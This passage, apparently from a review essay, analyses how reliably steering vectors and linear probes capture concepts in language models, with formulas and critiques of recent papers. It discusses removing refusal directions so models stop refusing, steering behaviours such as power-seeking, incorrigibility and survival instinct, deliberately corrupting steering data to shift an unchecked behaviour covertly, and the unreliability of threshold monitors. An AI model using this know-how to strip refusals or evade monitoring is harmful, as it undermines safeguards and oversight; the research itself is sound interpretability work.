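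Steering a model by adding vectors from a cone would be weak evidence that a concept has more than one direction, since even a poorly aligned vector can steer at a high enough λ. Removing the vectors is a stronger test. The squared cosines between a single direction z and perpendicular vectors can't sum to more than 1. Five perpendicular vectors that overlap equally with z can therefore each have a cosine of at most 0.45 with it, and removing one of them leaves, on average, at least 80% of the coefficient. If removing any one of the five stops most refusals, then either a small reduction in the coefficient is enough to take the model below some threshold, or refusal has more than one direction.

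A third possibility is that removing a vector that has little to do with refusal could still eliminate refusal. By the earlier formula, removal leaves a refusal coefficient of α sin²φ − e sin φ cos φ, where e is the activation's component along the error. The optimisation that produces a cone's vectors selects for suppressing refusals, so it may well have found errors along which e is large for every harmful request. For a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.3, an original refusal coefficient of 5 and e = 16, removal leaves 4.55 − 4.58, or about zero, but also removes a large component of something else.

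The simplest reply is that refusal has several causes, each of which may have a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for the decision to refuse it, and suppressing either might stop a refusal. If this explains the cones, vectors in the same cone should differ in how they respond to harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers.

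### The cylindrical account

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed direction for every concept but drops the requirement that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. As a counterexample to that requirement, it considers three concepts that can vary independently, such as the signs of a point's x, y and z coordinates. Their directions are perpendicular in three dimensions, but a plane can contain at most two mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product, so whitening can't make all three perpendicular there.

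The best we can do is spread the three directions evenly, for example as a = (1, 0), b = (0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, 0.87). Every pair then has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, so a push of λ along one direction changes the reading along each of the others by λ/2. Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, although in thousands of dimensions each overlap can be much smaller.

To see how overlap affects steering, we can compare a prompt's activation with and without an added instruction to express the target concept. The difference defines the central axis for that prompt. It contains more than the target concept, because an answer about crossword puzzles that has to mention C++ also changes in topic and format. If the target contributes (3, 1) to the difference and everything else contributes (2, −1), the total is (5, 0) and the axis is horizontal. The off-axis parts, +1 and −1, cancel, as they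 always do, because the axis is defined by the total.

A steering vector computed from other prompts will rarely point exactly along this axis. The vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) are both 11 degrees from it, but the first tilts towards the target concept and the second towards the remaining concepts. On this account, the first should bring out the target concept sooner. With more dimensions, a vector can tilt away from the axis in many directions, which Gao and colleagues summarise by a plane perpendicular to the axis, called the normal plane. One direction in this plane is the off-axis part of the target concept, and another is the main off-axis direction of the remaining concepts. The sensitive sectors are the wedges of the plane in which the target concept outweighs the remaining concepts.

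*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proves that the sensitive sectors cannot be determined from the difference vector alone if there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example of three directions in the plane, a + c = b, so a difference vector equal to b could consist of one unit of b, or of one unit each of a and c. The two mixtures give the same axis but different sensitive sectors. We can still calculate how far a steering vector leans away from the axis. The paper concludes that aggregate trends are reliable but the outcome for a single input is not.

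To look for the cylinder in real models, the researchers chose a prompt and a target sentence, then optimised twenty steering vectors, each of a different length, to make that sentence likely. They took the direction of greatest variation among these vectors as the axis and the next two as the normal plane. Across 2,451 cylinders in Gemma 2B, the three directions accounted for 95% of the variation. All twenty vectors for a prompt started as multiples of the same difference vector, which makes this result less impressive.

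A control with random directions is more informative. The loss, which is low when the target sentence is likely, varied by 6.05 along the optimised axis and by 1.59 along a random one. Around the axis it varied by 0.51, and by 0.07 for the random control. So the direction a vector leans does seem to matter, but on these averages its position along the axis matters about twelve times as much.

Gao and colleagues also tested consequences of the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they shrank the off-axis part of a steering vector, it took a higher λ both to make the concept appear and to make the text break down. They attribute both effects to the normal plane. But shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector should need a higher λ for both even if there is no cylinder.

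In another test, they compared pairs of prompts. If the difference vector determined the sensitive sectors, prompts with similar difference vectors should respond at a similar λ. The correlation was −0.034 in Gemma 2B, and 0.019 in a later check on Qwen2.5 14B. The hypothesis predicts this lack of correlation, but a noisy measurement of when the concept first appears would also produce it, as would any other cause that differs between prompts. A more convincing test would map the sensitive sectors for a prompt and then predict which new steering vectors will work on it. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that researchers can't verify directly.

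Even if this argument is right, each concept still has a direction z. But no single vector would be the best one to steer with for every input, so even a perfect estimate of z would steer some inputs poorly.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A direction estimated on short prompts may also stop working once a conversation is under way. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They prepared yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question with each answer, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. Their score, the margin, is the probe's reading for the true answer minus its reading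 for the false one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher overall.

In a warm-up experiment, the user said it was opposite day and asked for opposite answers. After two examples, the margin was negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The probe may have learned which answer the assistant is supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so it had to separate true from false in either case.

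They then replayed two conversations that other models had supposedly had. In one, the assistant discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The model's accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on consciousness questions. On general questions, it fell from 99.0% to 95.0% after either conversation. The chakra result is clearer, because people disagree about what counts as a factual answer on machine consciousness.

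Several variations suggest that the role the model is playing causes the change. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. In the chakra case, adding one exchange where the assistant criticised its earlier answers undid part of the reversal. A conversation Gemma had produced itself had much the same effect as a replayed one. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may not fade as models grow.

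This is good evidence that a fixed probe can fail, but weaker evidence that the direction moved. If z had rotated for the whole conversation, the readings for science questions should have become less accurate too. It is more likely that z stayed fixed and the coefficients of the chakra answers changed, because those answers are true within the role. Ravfogel and colleagues' account of why models encode truth supports this explanation, since a direction that helps predict the rest of a text should follow what the speaker treats as true. One could test this directly by fitting a new direction to activations from inside the conversation and measuring its angle to the old one.

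This reply keeps the single direction but changes what it represents. A lie detector needs a direction that represents what is true, but this one would represent what is true for the character being played. Adding more questions from empty prompts could not reveal the difference, because the two are the same in those prompts.

The steering results are harder to explain as a change in coefficients. Lampinen and colleagues estimated another direction, at the token just before the answer, and steering along it moved the model towards "yes" in short prompts. After the chakra conversation, the same steering moved the answers towards "no". Steering by a fixed amount adds the same amount of z whatever the starting coefficient, so its effect on the output shouldn't change sign if the later layers respond to z as before. Those layers must have responded differently, as nonlinear layers can when the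 context changes. However, the reversal occurred in only one of two cases, since steering still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. The experiment also used activations from a different position than the probes did, and Lampinen and colleagues caution that it doesn't test whether the factuality readings themselves affect behaviour.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even if a true direction exists, the effects of steering can't reveal it. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine it uniquely. Their argument concerns the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For small pushes, steering with a vector v changes the logits approximately in proportion:

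new logits ≈ old logits + λJv

The Jacobian matrix J describes how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v does not change the effect of v. These vectors v₀ form the null space of J. For example, if the output depended only on the first entry of a two-entry activation, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would steer identically although they are 79 degrees apart.

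The algebra is right, but how much it matters depends on the size of the null space. J has far more rows than columns, because a vocabulary has many more words than an activation has entries, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to lie in the null space for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space indirectly, from how activations vary. Over 200 prompts, nearly all the variation in Llama 3.1 8B fell within about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the dimensions would show no variation in any model of this width. Moving an activation along a direction with no variation can also still change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not compared the directions without variation to the null space of J.

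Their main experiment tests the prediction by adding noise. They computed difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 50 contrastive pairs for each trait. They then added a perpendicular random vector of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored each trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors for each trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With fifty, the average exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama, but no average was above 0.3.

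We would expect nearly the same result if the concept had a single direction z. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to z, so adding one to the steering vector hardly changes its component along z. The perturbation may also have been small. If the steering vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 11 degrees.

Another test in the same paper shows that these random vectors are not in the null space. In this test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. In Qwen, steering changed the logits by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding the perpendicular vector changed them again by 0.85 to 1.05 times that distance. In Llama, the ratio was 0.54 to 0.84. For a null-space vector, it would be about zero.

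Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. In Qwen, the first distance was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. But the ratio would be 0.71 if every direction had the same effect, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves it √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. The random vectors changed the output a good deal, but mostly not in the trait that the classifiers measured.

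Comparing two estimation methods challenges the linear picture more strongly. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a second vector for each trait, from the direction of greatest variance in the same texts. Its cosine with the difference-of-means vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the difference between the two vectors' steering effects (d) stayed below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. If both vectors raise the sentiment score, then behaviour doesn't determine the direction. But d would also be near zero if neither vector had any effect, so the result means little unless each vector is also compared with no steering.

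A further test on different kinds of prompt raises a problem for the claim of equivalence. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 on the kind of prompts the vectors came from. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores. But d already divides by the spread, so noisier scores would not by themselves raise it.

Their conclusion is moderate: "The limitation is representational, not functional." They argue that steering can work, but its success doesn't show that the model represents the concept by that vector. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the disputed experiments, since even an imprecise direction can steer. But activations for contrastive pairs are also evidence about z, and they determine one vector, δ, whether or not it represents the intended concept.

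### Comparing steering vectors with learned features

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) checks steering vectors by comparing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, instead of relying on the model's behaviour. If a steering vector encodes its concept, breaking it down into the autoencoder's features should turn up the feature for that concept more often than chance. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers. No combination of method and layer placed the right feature among the top twenty for more than 0.4% of concepts, or about four out of 950, and none did significantly better than chance.

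Some of the vectors aligned with features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors that Shukla trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the prediction also assumes that the autoencoder has learned a feature for the concept, that the feature is correctly labelled, and that the autoencoder can decompose steering vectors as well as the ordinary activations it was trained on. A recovery rate near zero therefore means that either the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, without showing which. There is independent reason to suspect the autoencoder, since Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point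 out that ordinary sparse autoencoders are not guaranteed to find the true concepts and may learn features that each mix several of them.

Such a low rate makes the reference more suspect. Difference-of-means vectors are often good enough to steer with, so we would expect a sound reference to recover at least the easy concepts. Shukla's proposed protocol compares recovery with calibrated chance levels, which guards against false matches but not against missed ones. To interpret a failure, researchers would also need to test how often the procedure finds the right feature when that feature is known in advance and the vectors are built to contain it.

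The matches with formatting are more useful because they don't depend on the missing features. They suggest that the positive and negative texts differed in layout as well as in the concept. Such a difference would cause an error in the estimated direction that better-matched pairs could reduce, so these matches support the view that estimation is the problem. The trained vectors' behaviour is also compatible with a single z, since a vector nearly perpendicular to z can still steer if λ is large.

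### Assumptions that would single out a direction

Hidden variables can't in general be recovered from data without assumptions about how they vary. Joshi and colleagues assume that this variation is sparse. They use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not all of them, such as descriptions of a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". They train a network to express the difference between the two texts' activations as a sum of as few concept changes as possible.

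An example with two concepts shows why this works. Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in colour, a third only in texture and a third in both. With the true directions as axes, a difference needs (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.33 nonzero coefficients on average. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a change in colour or texture alone needs two, and the average rises to 2. The sparsest description therefore uses the true axes. If colour and texture always changed together, every difference would need two coefficients on either set of axes, and we couldn't use sparsity to tell which set was the true one.

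Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the directions, apart from their order and scale, under four conditions. Activations must depend linearly on the concepts. The directions of the concepts that vary must be linearly independent, so there can be at most d of them. Together, the differences must cover all of these concepts. For any two of these concepts, some pairs must change one without the other, by amounts that vary continuously. The proof assumes that concepts are linear, so it can't show that they are. It also leaves the scale undetermined, so it doesn't provide a unit for the coefficient.

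Zhou and Klindt (2026) derive linearity in *Complete or Sparse*, rather than assuming it, for networks trained to classify. If the activation has at least as many dimensions as there are hidden variables that matter for the task, the best possible network represents those variables linearly. Whatever lies in dimensions the output ignores remains undetermined, much as in the null-space argument. If there are too few dimensions, the best representation is in general nonlinear. This is a reason to expect curved concepts when the variables outnumber the dimensions, at least in this simplified setting.

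Sparsity can also help with crowding. Zhou and Klindt show that the individual variables are recoverable, even when there are more of them than dimensions, if only a few are active at once and no two such combinations give the same reading. The three directions a, b and c meet this condition if each text contains only one of the concepts, but not if a text can contain two, because a and c together give the same reading as b.

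*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers a family of prediction tasks that all depend on the same few hidden dimensions but weight them differently. Data from sufficiently varied tasks determine the subspace that these dimensions span, but not the axes within it. Knowing the subspace would be enough for the days of the week, where only the plane matters, but a monitor that has to distinguish harmfulness from refusal would also need their separate directions within the subspace.

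Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that assuming sparsity, independence or varied environments might make it possible to recover a unique direction, but they did not test this. The assumption of varied environments is the closest to current practice. Marks and Tegmark relied on it when they trained probes on statements together with their negations.

Lampinen and colleagues' second probe shows the limits of using two environments. It still reversed on questions about chakras, because neither the ordinary prompts nor the opposite-day prompts included an assistant that had played a believer in chakras for a whole conversation.

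## How many examples a stable direction needs

A difference of means approaches its limit δ as researchers add pairs of the same kind, whether or not the concept has a single true direction z. The rate depends on how much the difference varies from pair to pair, and researchers can calculate it from only a few numbers.

### The sampling error of a difference of means

Let D be the difference between the two activations in one pair. Across all the pairs that researchers might have collected, D averages δ and scatters around it. Adding up the variances of its d entries gives its total variance, and dividing by the squared length of δ gives a ratio T:

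T = (total variance of D) / |δ|²

The estimate θ is the average of n such differences. Averaging n independent values divides the variance of every entry by n, so the error θ − δ has an expected squared length of T/n times that of δ. An error spread over many dimensions is almost perpendicular to δ. The squared length of θ is then about (1 + T/n)|δ|², by Pythagoras' theorem, and the angle φ between θ and δ satisfies

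cos²φ ≈ 1 / (1 + T/n)

With T pairs, the error is therefore as long as δ and the estimate is 45 degrees off. The number of dimensions enters the formula only through the total variance, so a difference of means can be accurate with far fewer pairs than dimensions.

The ratio T/n also gives part of the noise term that Adila and colleagues did not measure. On average, removing θ leaves a share sin²φ = T / (n + T) of the coefficient along δ. Reducing this share to 10% takes 9T pairs, and reducing it to 1% takes 99T.

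Researchers can estimate T from the cosine c between vectors computed from two separate sets of m pairs. Since c is about cos²φ, T is about m(1 − c)/c. Said and colleagues used groups of seven or eight topics, and the average cosines between groups imply a T of roughly 1 to 3 topics for English and 11 to 67 for Yoruba. If T is 67, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the long-run direction would take about 600 topics.

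The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and real pairs often aren't. Suppose that 150 pairs cover 15 topics, with ten pairs each, and that the errors of two pairs on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what the formula gives, so the average is about as precise as one from 41 independent pairs. Correlated errors are a realistic concern because language models write many of these datasets and tend to repeat themselves.

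### Concept activation vectors

Researchers who study image classifiers reached a similar result for a related object. Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector in 2018. It comes from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from randomly chosen examples. Concept examples are scarce, with about 50 per concept in one widely used collection, but random examples cost almost nothing. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. (This N is a count, not the noise total in the earlier theorems.)

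Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If β is the weight vector fitted with N random examples and β* is its limit as N grows, then √N (β − β*) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. Under a further technical condition, the total variance of β shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. For a difference of means, the total variance is the total variance of the random activations divided by N.

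The theorem requires the random examples to lie on every side of the concept examples' average, and extreme activations to be rare. It also assumes that, as N grows, β converges to a limit and the classifier's constant term changes at a matching rate. Because it assumes convergence, the theorem shows only how fast the vector settles down. Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments support this assumption. They varied N from 10 to 300 for images, tables, text and combined image-text models, including a small language model, SmolLM2 1.7B, and the variance fell approximately as 1/N in all of them. In their comparison on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time.

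The limit β* still depends on which concept examples the researchers used. Suppose the activations in each group have a total variance of 12|δ|². With 50 concept examples and 50 random ones, the expected squared error is 12/50 + 12/50 = 0.48 times the squared length of δ. Unlimited random examples reduce this only to 0.24 and raise the estimate's cosine with δ from 0.82 to 0.90. However, a stability test that reused the same 50 concept examples would show a cosine approaching 1 between the estimated directions as random examples were added.

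### Scores that don't settle when the vector does

A stable concept activation vector doesn't guarantee a stable score. The usual score, TCAV, is the share of pictures in a class for which moving the activation slightly along the vector would raise the model's score for that class. With a stripes vector and pictures of zebras, a TCAV of 1 means that this move would raise the "zebra" score for every picture, while 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV often stopped falling as N grew, and in most settings hardly fell at all.

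Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace this to the yes-or-no vote. The sensitivity of one picture varies with the choice of examples, and they model it as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The chance of a positive vote is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept has no effect on the picture, μ is zero and this chance is 50% for every N. More examples bring the sensitivity closer to zero but don't make its sign more predictable, so the variance of the vote stays at 1/4. If μ is 0.1σ, the vote does settle, and the chance that it is positive rises from 84% with 100 examples to 99.9% with 1,000.

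The traditional remedy is to split the examples into several sets, compute a vector from each and average the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this for TCAV scores, but not for the vectors themselves. Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the examples for one vector. In their model, with 1,000 examples and μ = 0.1σ, one vector gives an expected vote of 0.999 and a variance of 0.0008. Ten vectors from 100 examples each give an average of 0.84 and a variance of 0.013, so splitting makes the score less accurate and less stable. For a neutral concept, splitting helps by reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.025.

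Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity and α, unlike the concept coefficient of that name, sets how steeply the score rises around zero. One choice of α gives the same expected score as splitting, with about a third less variance. They consider √N/σ the most principled choice, because the score then equals the probability that μ is positive, given the data and no prior preference. For a neutral concept, however, this score doesn't settle as N grows either, because αS has a variance of 1 whatever N is. The score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance stays at 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the vote. With a fixed α, the score would settle at 0.5, but it would no longer equal the probability that μ is positive.

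In general, I think it is better to average vectors before making a decision, and to be suspicious of any decision that depends on a sign. A monitor that flags every text with a reading above a threshold is similarly unreliable for texts near the threshold.

### Braun's convergence test

Braun tested how many pairs of examples a steering vector needs to become stable in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions that each covered one behaviour. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 of the same pairs, with 25 trials per subset size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

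These cosines are somewhat inflated because each subset is part of the data used to compute the reference. A subset of 150 pairs is 30% of that data, so the two vectors share some of their errors. Using all 500 pairs would give a cosine of 1 however noisy the data were. The reference also contains sampling error.

We can correct for both problems if the pairs are independent. For a subset of n pairs from the 500, the expected cosine satisfies

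cos² ≈ (1 + T/500) / (1 + T/n)

A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs gives a T of about 24. Compared with a direction estimated from unlimited data, the direction from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.93, an angle of 22 degrees. Removing it by projection would leave, on average, about 14% of the coefficient along δ. Directions estimated from two separate sets, one of 150 pairs and one of 500, would have a cosine of only about 0.91 with each other.

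Braun doesn't report these corrected figures. They follow from the published thresholds if sampling is independent. Most datasets exceeded the thresholds, so for those datasets T is no more than 24. The threshold at 100 pairs gives a looser limit of 31.

The lengths of the individual differences provide a separate check, because the average squared length of D is (1 + T)|δ|². In the datasets where steering worked best, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which gives a T of about 3. Where it worked worst, a typical difference was more than four times as long, which gives a T of more than 15. This method slightly underestimates T, because the measured steering vector is a little longer than δ and the average squared length exceeds the square of the average length. The two calculations are therefore reasonably consistent.

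The table shows the cosine between θ and δ for these values of T and, in brackets, the average share of the coefficient that remains after removal.

| Independent pairs | T = 3 | T = 15 | T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 (23%) | 0.63 (60%) | 0.54 (71%) |
| 50 | 0.97 (6%) | 0.88 (23%) | 0.82 (32%) |
| 150 | 0.99 (2%) | 0.95 (9%) | 0.93 (14%) |
| 250 | 0.99 (1%) | 0.97 (6%) | 0.96 (9%) |
| 1,000 | 1.00 (0.3%) | 0.99 (1%) | 0.99 (2%) |

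The number of pairs needed varies by behaviour. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs for their evaluation-awareness directions, which would give a cosine of 0.92 with δ if T were 3, but only 0.72 if T were 15. A cosine of 0.72 may be enough for steering, since a fixed push along θ keeps 72% of its size along δ. But removing the component along θ would leave about half of the coefficient along δ.

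Braun also says that vectors computed from 200 to 500 pairs of one prompt type have cosines above 0.99 with each other, so resampling adds nothing. Part of this agreement may arise because the samples share pairs. If T is 15, two vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.94.

### Faulty labels

So far every pair has been correct. Suppose instead that a random fraction ε of the pairs has its positive and negative texts swapped. As in the earlier calculation for AlignEZ's self-generated pairs, the reversals cancel part of the signal, and the difference of means converges to

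(1 − ε)δ − εδ = (1 − 2ε)δ

Swapping the labels in some pairs shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. Its length falls to 60% of the original when 20% of pairs are swapped, and to 20% when 40% are swapped. Researchers can restore the strength of steering by tuning λ. Projection removal doesn't depend on the length of θ, because its formula divides by θ · θ.

Swapped labels shrink the signal but not the error in the average. Reversing a difference leaves its length unchanged, so swapping a fraction ε of pairs changes T to (1 + T) / (1 − 2ε)² − 1. If T is 24 with correct labels, it rises to 38 with 10% of pairs swapped, 68 with 20% and 155 with 30%. At 20%, the cosine for 150 pairs falls from 0.93 to 0.83, and restoring it to 0.93 takes almost three times as many pairs.

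The swaps also have to be unrelated to everything else in the texts. Suppose that 80% of the pairs have an average difference of (1, 0.5), where the first entry is the concept and the second is formality, and that the other 20% average (1, −0.5). With correct labels, the overall average is (1, 0.3), which is 17 degrees from the concept. Swapping the labels of only the second group changes the average to (0.6, 0.5), which is 40 degrees from the concept. A labeller who makes mistakes mainly on one kind of text can therefore turn the vector away from the concept, and a larger dataset from the same labeller will have the same error.

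### Deliberate and accidental corruption

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested how corrupted data affects steering in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They steered six behaviours: coordination with other AIs, short-sightedness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and incorrigibility. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing it. They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs and measured how far steering favoured the answer showing the behaviour. Steering mostly tolerated corruption of 10% to 20% of the data, but larger fractions could change its effects dramatically.

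Random text did the least damage. When the researchers replaced pairs with strings of random characters, the vector became shorter but its direction hardly changed. A pair of meaningless strings contributes nothing on average, so the vector should shrink to about 1 − ε of its length, compared with 1 − 2ε for swapped labels. With 30% corruption, that is 70% of the original length for random text and 40% for swapped labels. In the experiment, swapping labels did shorten the vector much more, and it too hardly changed the direction. With 800 pairs, swapping adds little sampling error. For example, if T is 24, swapping 20% of the pairs lowers the expected cosine with δ only from 0.985 to 0.96.

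The third kind of corruption replaced some pairs with correct pairs for a different behaviour. If the second behaviour has the direction δ₂, the vector converges to (1 − ε)δ + εδ₂, so its direction does change. The vectors for coordination with other AIs and incorrigibility had a cosine of −0.67. If they were equally long, replacing 20% of the coordination pairs would turn the vector by 13 degrees, and replacing 40% would turn it by 42 degrees and leave a third of its original component along δ. This kind of corruption had the strongest effect in the experiments, as expected from the formula.

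It also changed the second behaviour, which Anderson and colleagues consider the greater danger, since someone who checks only the intended behaviour may not notice. This is less alarming when the two behaviours are opposed. The clean coordination vector suppresses incorrigibility, with a component of −0.67 along that direction. On the same assumption of equal lengths, this component would be −0.17 after 30% corruption and about zero after 40%, at which point the vector would no longer suppress incorrigibility but would not yet promote it. When the two behaviours are similar, such as coordination and power-seeking with a cosine of 0.80, the clean vector already promotes both.

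Some of these cosines are surprising. The vectors for incorrigibility and power-seeking had a cosine of −0.57, although one would expect a system that resists correction to seek more power. This is possibly because the vectors also contain something other than the named behaviours, such as how the questions are worded.

Anderson and colleagues then replaced each ordinary average with a robust mean by Lee and Valiant. This method uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data and gives activations less weight the further they lie outside it. With up to 30% random text, the repaired vector steered as well as one from clean data. With swapped labels, it recovered most of the lost length and nearly matched clean data, except at 40% corruption. The robust mean also worked well when the injected behaviour was opposed to the original one. When the two were similar, it sometimes gave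 less weight to the genuine pairs and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour.

Other robust averages did worse, and most gave almost the same result as no repair. One that deletes outliers often found none. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations aren't normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are examples. They also computed a robust mean of the pair differences instead of one mean per class, but this usually removed less of the damage.

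With a larger dataset of 8,068 training examples, the results varied less between runs, but corruption still had a clear effect and the Lee–Valiant mean removed only part of that effect. This matches the formulas, since neither (1 − 2ε)δ nor (1 − ε)δ + εδ₂ depends on n.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes two other kinds of repair. Some methods select or cluster the pairs and drop those that disagree with the rest, while others rescale the data so that unusually large values count for less. Dropping disagreeing pairs will make the vector look more stable, because it reduces T. But if those pairs showed a different but genuine form of the concept, the stable vector would represent only part of the concept.

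### What more data cannot fix

Suppose that δ itself lies at an angle ψ to the true direction z, because the positive texts are also longer, say. If the sampling error is unrelated to this bias, the cosine between θ and z is about

cos ψ / √(1 + T/n)

With ψ at 30 degrees and T at 24, the cosine is 0.80 for 150 pairs and 0.87 for unlimited data. Unlimited data would lower the average share left after removal only from 35% to 25%. Making the texts in the 150 pairs equally long would lower it to 14% by eliminating the bias. After the first few hundred pairs, improving their quality usually helps more than adding pairs.

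An uncentred average is more biased, because it keeps the constant offset that Jorgensen and colleagues described. If the offset is perpendicular to the concept and five times as long, the average has a cosine of 0.2 with the concept, however many texts go into it. The offset cancels in contrastive pairs, but not every concept has a natural opposite.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested their remedy, subtracting the average activation over general training text, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating from English to French. They averaged activations from worked examples of each task and added the result, with and without centring, to the activations of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from the capital and translation tasks, and centring didn't help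 at every layer. How far the activations were off-centre didn't seem to predict where it would help.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar method for behaviours without matched opposites: subtract the average over the full dataset from the average over examples that show the behaviour. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the result is 1 − p times the difference between the averages with and without it, so only the length changes. Neither version controls for other differences between the groups as matched pairs do. For example, the average for fantasy stories minus the average for general text also contains whatever distinguishes stories from general text.

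The format of the prompt can matter even more than the texts. Braun built vectors for the same 36 behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour but different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Each vector came from 250 pairs. If T is 24, two separate estimates of the same δ from that many pairs should have a cosine of about 0.91, so sampling error can't explain most of these gaps, and the formats must have different limiting directions.

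Braun suggests that vectors differ between formats because their activations come from positions that require different computations. The activation comes from the answer itself when the answer is filled in, and otherwise from the point where the model is about to choose one. This can't be the only cause, because vectors from the three formats without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another.

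The formats also converged at very different speeds. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference in most datasets, which implies a T of about 1. This is unsurprising because every pair contains the same two contrasting instructions, and the vector may partly represent their wording. The faster convergence brought no clear benefit, since all seven formats raised the average preference for the intended answers and none was clearly best. However, the test questions had a filled-in answer and no instruction, which may have favoured vectors from similar prompts. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one format was usually easy to steer with the others, but which individual questions responded was much less consistent across formats.

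## How accurately a coefficient can be read from one activation

More and better pairs bring θ closer to z, but a monitor also has to read a coefficient from a single new activation. That reading can be wrong even when researchers know z exactly, because directions overlap under superposition, so h · z also includes contributions from other concepts in the text.

### Interference from other active concepts

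Suppose that k concepts are active in a text, meaning that their coefficients are not zero, and that z₁ is the one of interest. The reading is

h · z₁ = α₁ + α₂(z₂ · z₁) + … + αₖ(zₖ · z₁)

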